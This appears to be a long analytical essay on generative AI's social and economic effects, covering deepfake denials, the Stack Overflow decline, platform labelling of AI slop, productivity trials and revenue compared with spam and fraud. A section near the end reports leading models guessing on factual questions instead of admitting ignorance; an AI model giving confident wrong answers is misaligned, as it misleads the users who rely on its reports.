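This lets us put a number on the dividend. Suppose people believe that 10 of every 100 compromising recordings are fake. Without other evidence, they should give a denial a 10% chance of being true. If news about deepfakes (realistic recordings and pictures made or altered with AI) raises their guess to 40, they should give the denial a 40% chance, even if the real number of fakes hasn't changed.

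Digital signatures, which a camera can attach to prove where a recording came from, would protect some genuine recordings but make others easier to dismiss as fake. Suppose 90 of 100 recordings are genuine and 72 of those carry a signature. Nobody can plausibly deny those 72. But the 28 without signatures include all 10 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording is fake rises from 10% to 36%. People would then have more reason to doubt a protester's genuine video if it came from an old phone that can't add a signature.

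*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested the effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. When participants read about a politician's scandal, a false claim that the story was misinformation won back some support, more than an apology or silence did. When they saw the scandal on video, the claim had little effect.

That is good evidence that the dividend exists, at least for written reports, but it doesn't show that generative AI increased it, because a politician can cry "fake news" without mentioning AI. Nobody has shown that people who see more spam or slop become more willing to believe such denials. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that teaching people about deepfakes may also lead them to question genuine material, but it does not measure that effect either.

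*Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines a case from Sudan, a tweet in which a public figure named Ardol dismissed a recording as AI-generated, arguing that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Investigators established that the recording was authentic. Most commenters had already rejected his explanation because they thought AI could not produce the inside jokes and local slang. People who reply to a tweet don't represent the general public, and this reasoning will protect them less as models get better at slang.

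### Why people left Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is the clearest case of contributors leaving. New questions there have almost stopped since ChatGPT's release. Programmers could now ask ChatGPT instead, and the large number of bad generated answers on the site may also be part of the reason.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. The fall was largest for the most widely used programming languages, which had the most text in ChatGPT's training data. Votes on posts did not change much, which suggests that bad answers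 were not taking over.

People asking a chatbot instead of the site would explain this pattern much better than people fleeing spam would. Another study, by Gordon Burtch and colleagues, found no similar decline in Reddit's programming communities and suggested that social ties kept people there. A chatbot can give people answers, but it is a poor substitute for a group they have known for years.

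The decline is still a loss to the public, because an answer in a private chat can't help the next person with the same problem. But it happened mostly because programmers found a quicker source of help for work where the code has to run, rather than because of bulk text.

### Labels on AI-generated material

For platforms, labels were among the most common responses. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They found that 27 explicitly described how they governed AI-generated material:

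| What the platform did | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Applied its existing rules to AI-generated material | 25 |
| Asked users to disclose it, or labelled it | 18 |
| Gave users guidance or some control over what they see | 17 |
| Restricted the output of its own AI tools | 14 |
| Limited payment for AI-generated material | 6 |
| Put further restrictions on posting it | 5 |

A platform's published rules may have little effect. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that covered subjects such as politics and health or had AI-related keywords, and experts examined 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

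Rijsbosch and colleagues also uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools. The files carried the standard hidden markers that identify AI material, which should have made labelling easy, but the platforms labelled only 61% of them. The platforms also commonly removed the markers after upload, so copies downloaded and reposted elsewhere would no longer carry them.

Labelling had probably improved since 2025, when audits found that most labels came from the people posting, not the platforms. In one audit, TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts from accounts that use AI to publish in bulk. The audits used different samples, so their percentages don't show a reliable trend.

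Labels help least with the text that content farms and comment campaigns produce. The marking provision in the EU's Digital Services Act, which Rijsbosch and colleagues used as their standard, covers images, audio and video but not text. Text rarely carries a hidden marker, so a platform that wants to label it has to rely on an AI-text detector or the poster's honesty.

### What a label does to belief

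In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that AI labels made correct science posts less credible. The labels also made false posts more believable, according to The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible*. Readers who took the labels seriously would therefore have ended up worse informed.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, styled like the BBC's website. A label naming ChatGPT as the author lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy but didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. The study used a random sample of the British population,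 which makes it better evidence than most, but it ran in mid-2024, when many people knew little about generative AI.

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be able to pay student athletes. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants noticed and believed the label. A disclosed astroturfing message might therefore persuade as well as an undisclosed one, although an official who saw the label on 20,000 "letters from constituents" would at least know not to count them as 20,000 people.

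Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts with AI-generated images. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that labels in this study made AI images seem less authentic but made nearby unlabelled images seem more so. With only a third of deepfakes labelled, the other two-thirds could also seem more authentic.

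A yes-or-no label may also fail to tell users what they want to know. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) found that people distinguish slop from creative work made with AI, while TikTok, YouTube and Meta's platforms label both the same way. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite some studies that found labelled posts get less engagement, which gives creators a reason to avoid labels.

### Cutting off payment

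Losing income hurts a content farm more than having its content labelled. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious" content as a rule against "inauthentic" content, and clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn money through its partner programme. The company called this a minor update because such videos had long been ineligible. Like Google's search rule, YouTube's rule targets mass production rather than inaccuracy, and creators may still use AI.

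An item that costs ten cents to make loses money if the platform doesn't pay for it, however many people view it. But withholding payment works only if the platform recognises the item and the owner has no other income from it. A page that sends visitors to an outside website full of adverts can still earn money.

Gao and colleagues found six platforms that limited payment for AI-generated material. Three of them, Medium, Pixiv and Reddit, went further than YouTube and banned such payment outright. None of the six offered a specific way to appeal, so an honest writer wrongly flagged by a detector could lose income with no clear way to get it back. A flag matters less to someone running 50 accounts, who loses only one of them.

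Spotify said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months. The figure shows the scale of mass uploading but not how much of it came from AI.

### LinkedIn's slop button and other filters

On 30 July 2026, three weeks after Pangram published its figures, LinkedIn began testing an option to report a post because it "seems like AI slop". Bell (2026), in *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, notes that LinkedIn was also removing some of its own AI-writing features. More than a million people used the option in its first two weeks, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. LinkedIn's chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, said that views of what the company classed as slop were down 40% from a few weeks earlier.

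Views are the right thing to measure, because a post that nobody sees doesn't crowd out other posts. But LinkedIn decides what counts as slop, and it gave no starting figure. A 40% cut would leave about 6 slop posts in every 100 that members viewed if there had been 10 before, but about 24 if there had been 40. The fall could also be partly due to people learning to write posts that the classifier misses. In TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button*, a columnist asked why his feed was still full of slop, though one person's feed is hardly better evidence than the company's figure.

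A million people is also less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered members. Experiments on reviews and public comments found that readers do little better than chance at recognising AI text, so some of the million members will have clicked on dull posts written by people. That may not matter if the aim is to show fewer dull posts, but it would be unfair to use the clicks as proof that somebody used AI.

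Other platforms let users filter their own feeds. Gao and colleagues found that DeviantArt, Medium, Pinterest and Pixiv did so or planned to. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, lets users hide all AI-generated work from their search results, and Pinterest planned a "see fewer" option for subjects such as beauty and art. In July 2026 Substack began letting readers scan posts and comments with Pangram's detector. Filters are fairer than a ban to people who like AI art, but a filter that relies on disclosure misses AI-generated work when creators don't disclose it.

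Stack Overflow published one of the few results with a comparison group. The site showed some users a banner reminding them of its ban on generated answers. Moderators received fewer reports of AI-generated posts by those users, and the banner had no significant effect on how many questions got answers. Reports are an imperfect measure, because a warned user might disguise the text better, but a reminder barely inconveniences honest contributors.

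### The platforms' own AI tools

While writing these rules, many platforms also encouraged people to generate more content with AI. Gao and colleagues found that 17 of the 40 platforms offered users their own generative AI tools, nearly as many as had rules on disclosure or labels. Ten platforms themselves used AI to summarise users' posts, answer questions or produce other material. Quora, a question-and-answer site, publishes AI answers to some of its members' questions.

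Since 2023, LinkedIn had offered AI help with writing the kind of posts it was now asking members to report. When it introduced the reporting option, it also withdrew a feature called "enhance your post" and planned to replace it with one that only proofreads. That change is sensible, because proofreading corrects a member's grammar without supplying opinions or experiences she never had.

In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Users know its videos are made with AI, and a platform can label the output of its own tools far more reliably than content users upload from elsewhere. Nine of the platforms in Gao and colleagues' study said they automatically labeled the output of their own tools. These tools still add to the material competing for attention, and a platform that earns money from viewing time has less reason to object to slop that people watch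 than to slop that drives them away.

### Why Cloudflare's bot figure does not measure spam

In June 2026 Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, announced that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time. Many websites' traffic passes through Cloudflare. By late August, bots accounted for 61.9% of the requests it counted. Rogelberg took this as a sign that the "dead internet theory", the idea that machines have taken over the web, had proved accurate.

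The figure counts requests to load web pages, so it includes bots that read pages without posting anything. Prince attributed the rapid rise to AI agents, which may open dozens of pages for a single task. When kaztaira asked a model to collect the day's main AI news, the model made 34 requests in 70 seconds and returned nine stories.

Suppose 100 people open ten web pages each, and 50 of them also ask an AI assistant a question that takes it 34 requests to answer. The people make 1,000 requests and the assistants 1,700, so bots account for 63% of the traffic, about the same as Cloudflare's figure, even though nobody has published anything. But someone who opens LinkedIn in a browser and pastes in a generated post counts as human traffic.

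## Gains in work that has to be right, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the measured gains in ordinary office work looked modest compared with the 70% that Musser thought propagandists could save. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals two writing tasks each, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. Graders who didn't know who had used ChatGPT rated that group's work 18% higher.

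A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who did edit spent an average of 3.3 minutes, and longer editing didn't bring higher grades. Noy and Zhang pointed out that the tasks didn't require "precise factual accuracy" or knowledge of a particular company, because it would have been impractical for the graders to check facts. They had therefore measured how much ChatGPT helped honest people with writing where errors mattered little, and they expected a smaller gain in jobs where somebody has to check the text.

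Errors matter more in customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,179 support agents while a company gradually gave them an AI assistant. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the agents resolved about 14% more issues an hour, which works out to about 12% less time on each. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents gained little.

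A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the top performers. This result fits the argument from error tolerance fairly well, because a reply can be friendly even if it gets the customer's order wrong, whereas a refund based on the same mistake would be wrong.

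Noy and Zhang's percentage saving was smaller than Musser's but worth ten times as much money per text. Noy and Zhang's participants earned $17 an hour on average, so the 11 minutes saved were worth $3.12, while a 70% saving on Musser's 44-cent propaganda post is worth 31 cents.

### Programmers who worked more slowly

In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, even though programming should have been a good case for AI because code is easy to test. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in their own projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random, with even odds, whether the developers could use AI.

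The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the experiment they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. People's own estimates of how much time AI saves them are therefore weak evidence.

The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years and could do much of the work quickly without help. The projects had strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed each change. Code that runs correctly can still fail such a review, so checking it takes longer than running it.

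METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table compares its results with the earlier trials:

| Who used AI | Change in time per task | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals doing office writing, 2023 | −40% | – |
| Customer support agents | About −12% | – |
| Experienced programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
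| Newly recruited programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later ranges include zero, but METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment was unlikely to measure a large speed-up if programmers withheld the tasks where AI helped most.

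### Longer tasks and far more code

METR also measures what models can do on their own. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) compares models by their "time horizon" on mostly software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

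The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every reanalysis, but a consistent error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

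A small pilot suggests that people also work faster with better models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered only one task and did not measure how people performed without AI.

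Anthropic now uses AI to write most of its code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes that figure from an October securities filing. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Output can't have risen anywhere near 45-fold. A model can write longer code that does the same job, as Becker and colleagues warned. Engineers also have to decide what to build and find out whether it was worth building. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes instant, the project still takes half as long as before.

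Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from an earlier Anthropic figure, an eightfold rise in code for the second quarter of 2026. Assuming that each line was as good as before, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Even a doubling would be a larger proportional gain than any of the earlier trials found, and these researchers are highly paid.

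OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

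### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics tolerates almost no error, because one wrong sign can ruin a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That success rate can still be useful, because mathematicians may have spent years failing to solve an open problem, and a failed attempt does little harm if somebody can recognise it quickly.

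About 45% of the papers came with code for checking the proof by computer, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. Such proofs are written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the ones before it. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the argument or how confident it sounded. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, but that is usually much quicker than checking a long proof.

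The other 55% needed more human attention. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI also revised 14 others that day and made further fixes later in the month. Computers can check a large part of this work, but mathematicians still have to read much of it.

### Whether cheap checking explains the gains

Programming and mathematics support Narayanan and Kapoor's early point that a model can be extremely useful when the user can easily check its answers. A simple calculation shows why an agent that fails more than half the time can still save work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours. The person delegates it, checks the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. The average time is:

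checking time + (1 − success rate) × 180 minutes

| Time needed to check | Average time if the agent succeeds 23% of the time | Average time if it succeeds 46% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 149 minutes | 107 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 199 minutes | 157 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 259 minutes | 217 minutes |

At a 46% success rate, delegation saves time if checking takes less than 83 minutes. At 23%, the limit is 41 minutes. This is Musser's condition, where p is the success rate and α is the ratio of working time to checking time. The condition leaves out the price of the agent, which can be high. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October, based on the prices it charges customers.

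Work that is easy to check also helps developers train better models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. A computer can score millions of attempts if the answer is a number or a program that has to pass a test. A choice of research direction is harder to score because it may take a year to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and noted that work in both fields is easy to check automatically.

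Models are weaker at tasks that can't be checked quickly. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving, and METR called Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

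A task can still be hard when its results can be checked. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. A programmer can test inference code by running it, so those tasks must have been hard for some other reason.

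Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own employees' tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam thinks automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks over messier real ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for employees. These results are stronger evidence against using models to replace employees than against using them to help employees, who can discard bad work.

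Noy and Zhang's result is harder to explain by quick checking, because ChatGPT saved 40% of the time without anyone checking facts. An unreliable model can be worth using if its errors are either tolerable or quick to find, since both reduce the effort spent on checking. The finished work tends to be worth more when errors are quick to find than when they are tolerated. A quick test of a program can save a day of skilled labour, which costs far more than a fake review.

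### Leading models that still guess

Better proofs and programs haven't made every model reliable about facts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions and measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't give the right answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know. These were its figures in autumn 2026:

| Model | Developer | Share of questions it guessed on, out of those it didn't answer correctly |
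|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The 59% is a share of the questions the model fails to answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers and admits ignorance eight times. For someone who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, 13% of the 92 confident answers would be wrong, more than the 10% that Narayanan and Kapoor had thought too high for many applications.

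The firm's results support the critics on factual questions that are slow to check. They also show that models differ widely, so a business that would rather get no answer than a wrong one can choose a model that guesses far less often, though that model may be less capable at other tasks.

### What people use chatbots for

A big saving on a rare task may matter less than a small one on a common task, so these findings don't show which uses bring the largest total gain. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and academic economists examined about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, looking up information or writing, while programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

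By mid-2025 about 24% of ChatGPT messages concerned writing, and across the study roughly two-thirds of such requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. So about 8% of messages asked for new text, including love letters, work emails and any fake reviews. Spammers could also ask ChatGPT to reword an existing message, so their share could be higher than 8%. Still, the 8% figure is hard to reconcile with The Algorithmic Bridge's assertion that spamming, cheating and faking are the most common uses, unless cheating includes much ordinary homework help.

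Anthropic's customers are very different. In September 2025, its *Economic Index* classed 36% of its Claude chatbot's use as coding. Neither company's figure measures value, since a message might ask for a joke or start several hours of programming.

### Comparing the money

Revenue is a somewhat better guide, because customers normally pay only for something they expect to be worth the price. Fortune reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. Customers may gain much more than they pay, but they may also gain less, since the programmers in Becker and colleagues' study badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. The total also includes any revenue from spammers who use Claude.

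Estimates of income from trades where accuracy matters little are older and much rougher. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), by Justin Rao and David Reiley, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertise had combined worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, estimated that advertisers wasted about $13 billion a year on sites built mainly to show adverts. The FBI's internet crime centre received reports of $16.6 billion in fraud losses in 2024, while the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's 2025 report used surveys to estimate worldwide scam losses of about $442 billion.

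| Activity | Amount a year | Main problem with the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising by spam | $0.2 billion | Predates LLMs |
| Sites built to show adverts | $13 billion | Most of them probably didn't use AI in 2023 |
| Internet crime reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion | Many victims never report |
| Scams worldwide | $442 billion | Depends on what people tell surveys |
| Anthropic's sales | $68 billion | Counts payments, not customers' gains |

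AI's contribution to the amounts in the first four rows is only the extra income it brings. Even if AI had doubled the income from spam and advertising sites, the increase would be about $13 billion, less than a fifth of one AI company's annualized sales. Fake reviews and astroturfing would add to this, but the known sums from individual campaigns are in the millions.

Fraud could change the result. If AI increased criminals' takings by a tenth, they would gain $1.7 billion by the FBI's figure and $44 billion by the Alliance's. The larger sum would be comparable to Anthropic's sales, but might not match the gains of all the programmers and businesses that use AI. Only part of it would come from text that doesn't have to be true, because AI helped most in the phishing experiments when it supplied details that matched the recipient.

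All these comparisons probably undercount misuse. A usage study counts a request for 20 restaurant reviews as writing help, though the person asking may be a restaurant owner inventing customers. An operator who runs a downloaded model privately doesn't appear in the AI companies' records or revenue.

Honest uses also go uncounted. Programmers use downloaded models, as propagandists do, and a free chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement produces no sale. But people doing honest work will often let researchers time them, and companies like to advertise what they save, while spammers would have to admit to spamming to take part in a productivity study.
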